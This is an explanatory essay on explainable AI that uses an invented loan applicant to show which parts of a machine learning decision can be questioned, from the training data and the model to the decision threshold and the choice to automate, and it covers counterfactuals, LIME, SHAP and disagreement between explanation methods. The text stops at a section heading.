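# What can be questioned about a machine learning decision, including whether it should be automated

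## The parts of a machine learning decision

Machine learning is a method of building computer programs that make predictions by generalising from recorded examples. Banks use such programs to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, employers to estimate how a candidate will perform, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A machine learning decision is an action an organisation takes based on such a prediction, such as granting or refusing a loan. The people affected often want to know why a decision was made, and a research field called explainable AI develops methods for telling them.

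Research on explainable AI has mostly focused on explaining a model's predictions. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, compared earlier surveys and found that most concentrate on these explanations, while only a few deal with the data. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, holds that there is no limit in principle to the aspects of machine learning that people can and should question. To judge that claim, we first need to know what those aspects are.

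### The five parts of supervised learning

Räz's scheme describes supervised learning, in which every recorded example comes with its correct answer. An invented case shows the parts at a size that anyone can work by hand. Mara applies for a loan. She has an income of 30 and debts of 12, both in thousands of euros. The lender's program estimates her chance of repaying as

0.80 + 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt,

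where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. For Mara this comes to 0.80 + 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.80. The lender approves applicants at 0.90 or above, so it refuses her.

The five parts, with the letters Räz gives them, look like this in her case:

- The system, S, is the piece of the world that the predictions concern: people who borrow money and then repay it or default.
- The training data, D, are a sample from that system. They form a list of pairs (x, y), where x holds what the lender knew when someone applied (income and debt) and y holds what happened afterwards (repaid or not). The recorded quantity y is the target, the thing the program learns to predict.
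- The predictor, F, is the input-output function, which settles what prediction goes with what x. Räz writes predictions with a hat, ŷ, to keep them apart from the recorded answers. Mara's ŷ is 0.80.
- The model, M, is the mathematical structure that computes F. Here it is a linear formula with three learned numbers, or parameters: 0.80, 0.02 and −0.05.
- The optimisation procedure, O, adjusts those parameters so as to make a chosen measure of error, the loss, as small as it can on the training data.

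Developers usually hold back some records as a test set, then check whether the predictor does well on cases it was not fitted to.

O sets machine learning apart from older software. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) points out that the creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, whereas the creators of a learning program specify only how it learns to make them. Nobody at the lender had to decide that a thousand euros of debt should count five percentage points against an applicant, because the fitting produced that figure. But people chose the records, the loss and the linear form, and Mara can ask about each of those choices.

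Räz treats the predictor F as a property of the model M, its input-output profile, and models with very different structures can share the same profile. The lender could replace the formula with a huge table that has one row for every combination of income and debt. The table would be a different model computing the same predictor, and Mara would get 0.80 from either. Models of the same form can also compute different predictors. If the lender keeps the linear form and fits it to other records, the parameters will probably change, and so will some people's predictions. An objection to what the lender's program predicts is therefore separate from an objection to how it reaches its predictions, such as that nobody can follow the calculation, and a lender might fix one problem without fixing the other.

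### From a prediction to a decision

Räz says that his diagram of the five parts lacks context, such as the system's purpose and the people its output affects. The decision rule, which turns a prediction into a decision, and the choice to automate are part of that context. Both belong on the list of parts because Mara's refusal depends on them as directly as it depends on the formula.

The formula yields the number 0.80 for Mara, and the lender refuses her because its rule treats 0.80 as too low. Räz's notation blurs this distinction between output and decision, since in one of his examples a person receives "a decision" that is simply the output of F. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) make the distinction the main subject of *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*. They argue that a prediction affects no one until some rule or policy connects it to an action, and they use the example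 of a bank loan to show that the prediction alone cannot settle what the bank should do.

Let p be the chance that the applicant repays. The bank gains α if she does and loses β if she defaults. If it declines her, it can put the money into other business and earn γ. Lending then has an expected profit of p × α − (1 − p) × β, and declining has a profit of γ. A bank that wants the most profit should lend when the first figure exceeds the second, and rearranging gives the condition

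p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose, using invented amounts in thousands of euros, that Mara's lender gains 1 on a repaid loan, loses 9 on a default and has no better use for the money, so γ is 0. The cut-off is calculated from these amounts, without Mara's income or debts, and comes to 9/10, the lender's 0.90. At Mara's 0.80, the lender expects to lose 1.0 (0.80 − 1.80), so it declines. If the lender charged more interest and gained 3 on a repaid loan, the cut-off would fall to 9/12, or 0.75. Mara would then get the loan on the same prediction, provided the higher interest did not make her less likely to repay. If instead the gain stayed at 1 and the lender could earn 0.5 elsewhere, the cut-off would rise to 0.95.

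A fully automated decision still needs a rule. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) points out that a court releasing defendants automatically based on a risk score would still need a threshold below which it releases them. Someone has to set that threshold, and Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that the managers who make such choices commonly work in a different department, or even a different company, from the data scientists who build the model. The person who can tell Mara why she scored 0.80 may therefore not know why the lender requires 0.90. Decisions are also harder to check than predictions. One can compare a prediction with what later happened, but a decision has no recorded right answer, so one has to judge it by its purpose and consequences.

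Scantamburlo and colleagues go further and claim that a prediction model cannot itself be the source of unfairness, only its use can. This is more contentious, because some philosophers think that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them. The three authors set this debate aside, and the distinction between prediction and decision holds whichever side is right.

The choice to automate comes first. Someone at the lender chose to have a formula and a cut-off decide applications like Mara's, when a loan officer could have read each file. This choice is separate from the decision rule, because a lender can also show the estimate to an officer and let her decide. The reasons for and against automating depend more on the kind of decision than on the details of the formula.

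Other authors divide the process differently. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) distinguishes the need to explain data, models and predictions. Paterakis and colleagues list six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality, and the channel through which explanations reach the user. The last two are useful additions to Räz's scheme, since Mara might well ask how often the lender's estimates are wrong. But neither list includes the decision rule or the choice to automate, so an applicant could get a full answer on every item without learning why the threshold is 0.90.

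### What is explained and what does the explaining

Räz takes an explanation to be, as a first approximation, an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that φ?". Philosophers of science call the φ, the thing to be explained, the explanandum. Whatever does the explaining is the explanans. In his stock example the explanandum is that a window shattered, and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. (Technical papers sometimes use the second word more narrowly. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanation methods, the explanans is the output of such a method, for instance a heatmap over an image.)

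An explanation need not cite a cause, as we do when we say that a rock broke a window. Mara's 0.80 follows from her income, her debts and the formula, as a sum follows from its terms. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that the same is true of machine learning systems generally, because they are mathematical objects, and that explaining them means showing what depends on what. The output depends on the input, and the function that the system computes depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure. A change in any of these could change the result.

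Once explanandum and explanans are apart, one can see that they may come from different parts of the system. Räz builds a classification on this. He sorts explanations into what he calls interpretability types, by stating which part they explain and which parts they draw on to do it. With an arrow running from explanans to explanandum, M → ŷ is an explanation of a single prediction by means of the trained model. Many standard tools are of this type, among them saliency maps, which highlight the features of an input that mattered most to its classification. An explanation of the type {M, O} → F accounts for the whole predictor by way of the model and the procedure that fitted it. Extending the idea to the decision rule and the choice to automate gives a range of questions for Mara:

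| Mara's question | What she wants explained | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Why did I get 0.80? | The prediction | Her income and debts, and the predictor |
| Why does a thousand euros of debt take off the same amount at every income? | The predictor | The model, whose linear form has only one number for debt |
| Why is that amount 0.05? | The predictor | The training data and the optimisation procedure |
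| Why did the lender refuse me? | The decision | The prediction and the decision rule |
| Why does a formula settle this? | The choice to automate | The lender's reasons |

People sometimes say that those affected by such decisions have no interest in the inner workings of models, a claim Räz calls ambiguous. Mara may not want the model or its training explained to her, in which case neither is her explanandum (the thing to be explained). But she may still need facts about both in her explanans (the facts that explain it).

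Suppose Mara has only black-box access, so she can enter figures and read off estimates. If she knows that the formula is linear, she can recover it in three tries. Zero income and zero debt give 0.80. An income of 5 thousand with no debt gives 0.90, so each thousand of income adds 0.02. A debt of 10 thousand with no income gives 0.30, so each thousand of debt subtracts 0.05. She now knows the entire predictor and can explain how it produced her own estimate of 0.80. But she cannot learn from further tries why debt weighs as much as it does, because that depends on which old loans the lender used to fit the formula and what error the fitting reduced. If those loan records came mostly from a recession, say, she would have a good objection to the 0.05, but she could not discover it by entering figures.

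Buijsman describes a real example from facial recognition, where systems were far less accurate on faces with darker skin than on faces with lighter skin. The thing to be explained was a feature of the predictor, and the explanation was in the training data, which consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. When developers made the data more representative, the gap shrank considerably, which is decent evidence that the diagnosis was right.

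An explanation that draws on more parts is not always better. One could give Mara the whole history of her prediction, with every record and every step of the fitting, but Räz denies that this would explain anything, because nobody could take it in. Interpretability types specify which parts an answer may draw on, but not how much of each to include.

Some philosophers doubt that "explanation" is the right word. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining the whole model, and argues that scientific explanation of either is out of reach for deep neural networks (models with many layers of simple connected units). He says that an explanation has to be true, and that nobody can verify which of many equally accurate parameter settings produced a given output. This second claim seems too strong, because the textbook passage he relies on concerns whether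 training data can single out one setting, and an organisation that runs a model has the actual setting on file. He also objects that, even with every parameter in view, nobody can say in intelligible terms how the inputs of a large network affect its output, and this objection is harder to answer. Mara's formula avoids the problem only because it is so small.

People who ask why a lender turned them down often want a justification, as Beisbart and Räz note, and explaining how an output came about is at most a step towards one. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that giving someone's reasons assumes they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that neither opaque models nor the methods for explaining them satisfy that assumption. The lender does have concerns and beliefs. It had reasons for setting the threshold at 0.90, for picking those records and for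 using a formula at all, and Mara can fairly ask what they were.

### Language models

Räz's scheme fits a loan formula better than it fits a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and he concedes that supervised learning may no longer be the most successful approach now that such models exist. The parts of the scheme still apply to language models, but less neatly. Developers typically train a language model in several stages. They first fit it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, then adjust it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it again to earn higher scores from human raters or automatic checks. There are therefore several sets of training data and several optimisation procedures, and each stage starts with the parameters from the previous stage. The predictor takes in a text and returns probabilities for the next fragment,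 which the program uses to build its answer one fragment at a time.

Suppose a lender asked a general-purpose language model to assess Mara. The input would include the lender's written instructions as well as her details, so the wording of those instructions could also be questioned. The target would be different at each stage of training, and it would never be loan repayment unless the lender had added a stage of its own. The lender would still need a rule for turning the model's answer into a yes or a no, and it would still have chosen to automate the assessment.

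## Wording the question: what a contrast leaves out

When Mara asks the lender "Why did you refuse me?", the lender could truthfully reply that her debts were too high for her income, that its cut-off is 0.90, or that it lets a formula decide all loans of this kind. These replies are compatible because each answers a different question that her words could express. What she learns depends on which question the lender thinks she is asking.

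### The parts of a why-question

An influential account of such questions comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who asks this may want to know why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he did not hand it back, but it does not explain why he chose an apple. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has three parts:

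- The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained, here that Adam ate the apple.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic: that Adam ate the apple, that he ate the pear, and so on.
- The relevance relation is the kind of reason the questioner is after, such as the events that led up to the eating, or Adam's motive.

The question is the triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a statement that bears R to P and X. Speakers rarely state X or R, since the context usually makes them obvious.

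Two people can agree on the topic and the contrast and still want different kinds of reason. If someone asks why blood circulates, you can answer that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Naik and Turán (2020), who apply van Fraassen's account to explainable AI in *Explanation from Specification*, note that a "why" question can be a request for a cause, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function. If Mara wants a justification, "Your estimate was 0.80 and our cut-off is 0.90" doesn't answer her question, because it leaves open whether 0.90 is a defensible cut-off. Wesley Salmon gives a similar example in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). When people ask in court why a medical school admitted a minority applicant over a candidate with somewhat better qualifications, they want the ethical basis of the decision.

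### When to reject a question

On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that at least one true statement gives a reason of the requested kind. The question arises only if the people talking already accept the first two presuppositions and know nothing that rules out the third. Otherwise, the right response is to reject the question and correct the mistake behind it. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" Hoffa, an American union leader, had vanished, but as far as Salmon knew, nobody had established that he was murdered, so there was no established murder to explain.

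Mara might ask, "Why is 12 thousand over your debt limit?" The lender has no debt limit. Its formula weighs debt and income together, so the lender would approve the same debt for someone with an income of 35 thousand. If an employee helpfully answered that defaults rise with debt, Mara would still believe there was a limit. She cannot see the formula, so she depends on the lender to correct the mistake.

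A lender may decline to answer "Why does a formula decide this, rather than a loan officer?", but by the same test it cannot claim that the question rests on a mistake. The question correctly presupposes that a formula decides, that an officer does not, and that the lender had some reason for arranging things that way.

### What each question holds fixed

A contrast also settles which things an explainer treats as changeable. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a fatal road accident. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner and the carriage-builder can both be right. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the accident need not have happened if the driver had had a clear view,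 while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes.

Räz works through a similar sequence of questions for machine learning. He starts with "Why did this person get this prediction?", which names no contrast, so in principle the whole history of the prediction is relevant. "Why did she get a no rather than a yes from this predictor?" limits the answer to how the predictor sorts inputs. "Which inputs close to hers would have got a yes?" limits it further, to how the predictor behaves near her own details. Researchers call the answers to this last question counterfactual explanations, because they state which change to the input would have changed the output, and there are many methods for computing them. Mara's are easy to find by hand. She would have got the loan with debts of 10 thousand instead of 12, or with an income of 35 thousand instead of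 30.

Räz also considers a question of another sort: "Which predictor produced this prediction?" Once Mara knows the answer, she can go on to ask why the lender used that predictor rather than another one that might have approved her. His argument for leaving room for such questions runs roughly like this:

1. A contrast restricts the answer to facts that bear on the difference between the alternatives.
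2. A contrast between inputs compares what a predictor gives for Mara's details with what the same predictor gives for other details.
3. Since the predictor is the same on both sides, the reasons for using it fall outside the answer.
4. Those reasons may be exactly what needs explaining.

To support the last step, Räz cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has proposed that opaque models sometimes predict no better than models people can understand. Räz thinks that where this is true, it may be reason enough to challenge a decision, and that no list of nearby approved inputs would reveal it.

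Asking about nearby inputs also leaves the 0.90 cut-off fixed. If the lender tells her to pay off 2 thousand, she learns how to meet its requirements but not whether they are sensible. The question is still a good one for someone who wants a loan next month, and she can ask it without accepting the formula. It becomes a problem when it is the only question the lender will answer.

Räz uses this argument to claim that there is no limit in principle to what people can and should question. His list includes the predictor, the model, the optimisation, the data and the fact that anyone makes decisions at all. The argument supports "can" better than "should". If one question holds a part fixed, someone can word another question that varies it, so people can question any part. But whether Mara should question a particular part depends on whether she has reason to suspect it, and on practical limits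 such as time and access, which the argument does not address.

The last item on his list is also ambiguous. Someone could be asking why a formula makes the decision, or why anyone has to make it. A lender with limited money must turn some people down, so Mara's question is about the formula. But a school could stop ranking its pupils, so a question about its ranking could have either meaning.

### A class with only one A

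Sometimes a question takes as given a real limit on what could have happened. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) discusses an example that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave in 1981. A teacher with 50 students decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. One student, Mary, writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The right answer to why she got it is that she wrote the best exam in the class. Saying that her exam was original and thoughtful is not enough, because several other students could have written exams like that and still not have got the A.

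Even the right answer leaves open why the teacher gave only one A. The reason is the teacher's decision to grade on a curve, not anything in the students' exams. If Mary had been ill, some other student would have got the single A. If the teacher could give any grade to any student, the class would have 3⁵⁰ possible results, or about 7 × 10²³. The curve leaves about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, fewer than one in 200 million. Garfinkel calls such limits structural conditions, and Haslanger emphasises that they are features of the world as well as of the conversation.

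Haslanger uses the example to introduce structural explanation, which explains what happens to an individual by its place in a larger whole whose parts constrain one another. She illustrates the idea with a dog treat stuffed inside a ball. The treat ended up in a gully because the ball rolled there, and it would still have ended up there if she had thrown the ball a little higher or put some spin on it. An explanation that cites the ball therefore remains correct under small changes that would make a step-by-step account of the treat's movements wrong. The philosopher Lauren Ross has since given a causal version, in which social structures explain outcomes by acting as causal constraints. Haslanger points out that once we know the structure, we can ask why the individual is in it and why this structure exists rather than another.

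Mara's lender compares each applicant's estimate with 0.90, not with other applicants' estimates. But another lender might have money for only 100 loans and give them to the applicants with the 100 highest estimates. Mara might then get a loan by paying off some debt, but another applicant would lose one. If every applicant did the same, the lender would refuse as many people as before. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refuses so many people has to ask about the limit of 100 loans.

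### Whether every explanation needs a contrast

Some researchers would object that Mara's open question is not yet a proper request for an explanation. According to Räz, the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed social science research on explanation, holds that all explanations are contrastive. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on Miller's review and argue that why-questions call for explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive. Contrastive explanations make good practical sense, because the contrast shows the lender what it can leave out.

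Räz offers two counterexamples. The first is the open question. If it concerns only the predictor, and the predictor is simple, the lender can answer it in full by stating the predictor. Mara's formula fits on one line, and anyone who has it can work out every contrast between inputs. The second is "Which input produced this prediction?" The answer, an income of 30 and debts of 12, partly explains the 0.80 without any "rather than". It could also be very useful, for instance if a clerk had mistakenly entered Mara's debts as 21. But this second counterexample is less convincing because it is not a why-question, and Räz has to loosen his own working definition of an explanation to include it.

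Defenders of contrasts can reply that even an open question contains one. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a philosophical study, points out that a plain "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased as a contrast with no apparent change of meaning. Mara's question might become "Why did I get 0.80 rather than some other estimate?" Räz could accept this and concede very little. Mara could have got another estimate through different details, a different formula or different loan records, so a contrast this broad holds no part of the system fixed. Who picks the contrast therefore matters more than whether every explanation has one. Naik and Turán repeat Miller's warning that it can be difficult to find out which contrast people have in mind, and a lender that has to guess can choose the one it finds easiest to answer.

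Broader questions, though, are more likely to be too vague to answer. Nobody can grasp the whole predictor of a large neural network, and Räz accepts that people then have to rely on approximations or particular counterfactuals. Van Fraassen goes further and imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests. He says no why-question would arise for it, so it would have all the information about an event but no explanation. If he is right, a complete file on Mara's loan would explain nothing until someone asked a specific question about it.

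These are good reasons not to expect one complete answer to an open question, but Mara can still use the question to find narrower ones that people can answer. Starting with the open question also lets her choose the contrasts herself.

### Why context cannot make any answer adequate

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen in 1987 that if context settles what counts as relevant, the right context could make any answer acceptable. Salmon restates the objection in his book. Van Fraassen's definitions allow the relation R to be any set of ordered pairs. So for any fact P and any true statement A, we can choose an R that holds only between A and ⟨P, X⟩, and "Because A" then counts as an answer to "Why P?"

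Their example is the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, with other dates as the alternatives and the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. An astrologer answers with a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth. Van Fraassen grades an answer by how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. The astrologer's answer gets top marks on all three, because the description is true, the astrologer's theory makes that date far likelier than any other, and no other answer does better by that theory.

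Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen would reject the question before grading any answer to it. He says that context can select only from scientifically relevant factors, and accepted science has no place for astral influence. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context. They seem right about what van Fraassen meant, but Salmon also has a point, because the restriction appears in van Fraassen's informal remarks but not in his formal account. Both sides agree that something besides the questioner's interests has to limit the answers.

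Räz takes the same view of machine learning. An adequate answer to the question about nearby inputs must draw on the predictor's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get a yes and inputs that get a no. Mara's situation determines that she is asking about nearby inputs, and the formula and the cut-off determine the answer. Suppose the lender told her that it refused her because she applied on a Tuesday. Even if she did, that would not explain the refusal, because the formula has no term for the day of the week and the same details would have produced 0.80 on a Wednesday.

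### Letting one part vary at a time

To keep control of the contrast, Mara can first write down the open question, "Why did the lender refuse me?", without a "rather than". Below it she can write narrower versions, noting what each lets vary and what it holds fixed. For each one, she can then ask whether the decision would have been different and what reason the lender had for its choice.

| Narrower question | What it lets vary | What it holds fixed |
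|---|---|---|
| Which nearby details would you have approved? | Her income and debts | The formula and the cut-off |
| Why a linear formula rather than another kind of model? | The model and its estimates | The loan records, the measure of error and the cut-off |
| Why did the fitting reduce this error rather than another? | The optimisation procedure and the parameters | The loan records, the linear form and the cut-off |
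| Why these old loans rather than others? | The training data and the parameters | The linear form, the measure of error and the cut-off |
| Why 0.90 rather than a lower cut-off? | The decision rule | The formula |
| Why a formula rather than a loan officer? | The choice to automate | The fact that the lender must decide |

Every row except the first also holds Mara's own details fixed. When she lets one part vary, whatever depends on it has to vary too. If she asked about the old loans but kept the three parameters at their present values, she would always find that the choice of loans made no difference.

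Suppose again that most of the old loans date from a recession, and that fitting the formula to loans from ordinary years would lower the weight on debt from 0.05 to 0.04 and leave the other two numbers unchanged. Mara's estimate would then be 0.80 + 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.92, and she would get the loan. The lender might still defend using those records, perhaps because it expects another recession. But Mara now knows that her refusal depended on them, and she can ask the lender to justify using them. She cannot refit the formula herself, so she needs the lender or someone with access to its records to do it.

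Changing one part at a time can miss parts that alter the decision only in combination. If the other records lowered the weight on debt only to 0.045, Mara's estimate would rise to 0.86, still below the lender's cut-off of 0.90. If the lender kept the formula and lowered the cut-off to 0.85, her estimate of 0.80 would still be too low. With both changes, she would get the loan. So when no single change alters the decision, she should try changes in pairs before she concludes that a part played no role.

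This kind of calculation does not work for the last row of the table. Nobody can work out from the formula what a loan officer would have decided about Mara, so she has to ask for the lender's reasons for automating and judge whether they are good.

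## Questioning the prediction

Mara's narrowest question is why her details led to 0.80, with the lender's whole system taken as given. Buijsman notes that most technical explanation methods address this kind of question, while few tools help explain why a system computes one function rather than another. Three of the best-known methods are counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP. Before using any of them, Mara should check that the lender had her details right.

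### Checking the record

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes an applicant, Anne, who believes that a lender refused her because her salary is too low. In fact, her application listed her salary with some digits transposed. Studying the predictor would not correct Anne's belief, because the predictor handled the figure on file correctly.

Suppose again that a clerk had entered Mara's debts as 21 thousand instead of 12. Her estimate would have been 0.80 + 0.60 − 1.05 = 0.35, and a lender explaining that result could have told her to pay off 11 thousand, nearly everything she owes. With the right figure, she needs to pay off only 2 thousand, but the lender still refuses her. Suppose instead that the file shows 12 thousand because the lender missed a recent repayment of 2 thousand. Correcting that mistake raises her estimate to 0.90, and she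 gets the loan.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), a paper on contesting automated decisions, counts wrong information as grounds for contesting a decision if correcting it would change the outcome. Only the missed repayment meets that condition, though Mara has good reason to want both mistakes corrected.

She has only two entries to check, so she doesn't need an explanation method. If there were hundreds, it would help to know which ones affected the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests using counterfactuals to help decide which recorded details to check for errors.

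### Counterfactuals as a search for the nearest input

By Wachter and colleagues' definition, a counterfactual explanation changes some of a person's details and keeps all the others as they were. To find one, a computer looks for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, f is the predictor, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures the distance between two inputs. The first term penalises a candidate input x′ if its output differs from y′, and the second penalises it for being far from x. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats this until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search adjusts the input and keeps the predictor's parameters fixed.

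Mara already knows that an income of 35 thousand or debts of 10 thousand would bring her to exactly 0.90. She could also get there by earning 2.5 thousand more and paying off 1 thousand of debt. Which of these is nearest depends on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues' first choice is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data, and add up the results. If the median absolute deviation is 10 thousand for income and 5 thousand for debt, the income change has a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, the debt change 2/5 = 0.4 and the mixed change 0.45. The lender would then tell Mara to pay off debt. If incomes varied twice as much among its applicants, the income change would have a distance of only 0.25, and the lender would tell her to earn more.

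The choice of distance matters just as much in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, a test score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for the nearest input with an average prediction. Using plain squared distances, the search returned a test score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Using the median-based distance on the same network, it left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the test score to 32.4.

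Mara's two simplest counterfactuals call for different actions. She might pay off 2 thousand from savings this week, while earning another 5 thousand could require a promotion or a second job. Neither explains the formula or the cut-off, both of which stayed fixed during the search.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any predictor, however complicated, without looking inside. It has five steps:

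1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the predictor on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to those outputs, so that nearby copies count for more.
5. Report the simple model's parameters as the explanation.

For Mara, a linear fit on income and debt would return weights of 0.02 and −0.05, because the lender's formula is already linear near her details. LIME is more useful when the predictor is nonlinear. Suppose a lender's neural network ignores the first 10 thousand of debt and heavily penalises anything above that. LIME would give debt a weight of about zero for an applicant who owes 5 thousand, and a large negative weight for one who owes 15 thousand. Both weights are correct locally, but if the first applicant concludes that debt doesn't matter and borrows another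 10 thousand, the network will heavily penalise the 5 thousand she owes above the threshold.

Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore compare such approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and small scales. An engineer knows roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but an applicant given a list of weights usually has no idea how far they hold. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a predictor is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies of the input and reporting the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) added that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

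Using LIME to explain one prediction can also raise questions about other parts of the system, such as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. It took a person who knew the subject to recognise this as a fault in the data.

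### SHAP: dividing up the gap from an average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction, and divide it among the features. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

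The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. This amounts to revealing the person's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the prediction changes when feature i is revealed.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 32 thousand, debts of 10 thousand and an estimate of 0.94. This example ignores the cap at 1 and assumes that income and debt are unrelated. Revealing Mara's income of 30 thousand lowers the estimate to 0.90, and revealing her debts of 12 thousand lowers it further to 0.80. In the other order, her debts lower it to 0.84 and her income lowers it to 0.80. Either way, income contributes −0.04 and debt −0.10. The order never matters for a linear formula with unrelated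 features. In that case, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out, each feature's share is its weight times its difference from the average, here 0.02 × (30 − 32) for income and −0.05 × (12 − 10) for debt.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole gap, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for the method once someone has chosen what to compare the person with, but it doesn't show what that comparison should be.

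If the lender compared Mara with applicants who only just passed, whose average income might be 36 thousand and average debts 12 thousand, the baseline would be 0.92. Her income would then account for −0.12 and her debts for nothing. That would make income the only reason for her refusal, whereas debt is the main reason in the other comparison. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes official guidance on a US credit regulation that suggests both comparisons as ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal.

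### When methods disagree about the same case

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often such conflicts occur. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees called it a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since methods use different scales.

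The authors then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models and four datasets. Some of their results were:

- On a set of 4,937 criminal defendants described by seven features, they explained a neural network's predictions. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features.
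- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In the same study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, compared pairs of explanations for the defendants data. In 68% of responses, they said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they chose between methods, they often cited a method's theory or publication date, or said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve such conflicts or showed no idea how to resolve them. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. The evidence that methods disagree is much stronger than the evidence about how practitioners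 handle the disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues suspect that as models grow more complex, explanation methods are more likely to produce explanations that are false in different ways. That may be true, but Mara's case shows that methods can also disagree when both are right. LIME gives debt more weight than income because a thousand euros of debt moves her estimate more than a thousand euros of income. SHAP compares her with applicants who just passed, and gives her debts no share because those applicants owe as much as she does. When two explanations conflict, it is worth checking whether they measure the same thing before deciding that one is wrong.

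*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might reduce practitioners' confusion, but agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model, because both can be wrong.

### From a feature to something a person can do

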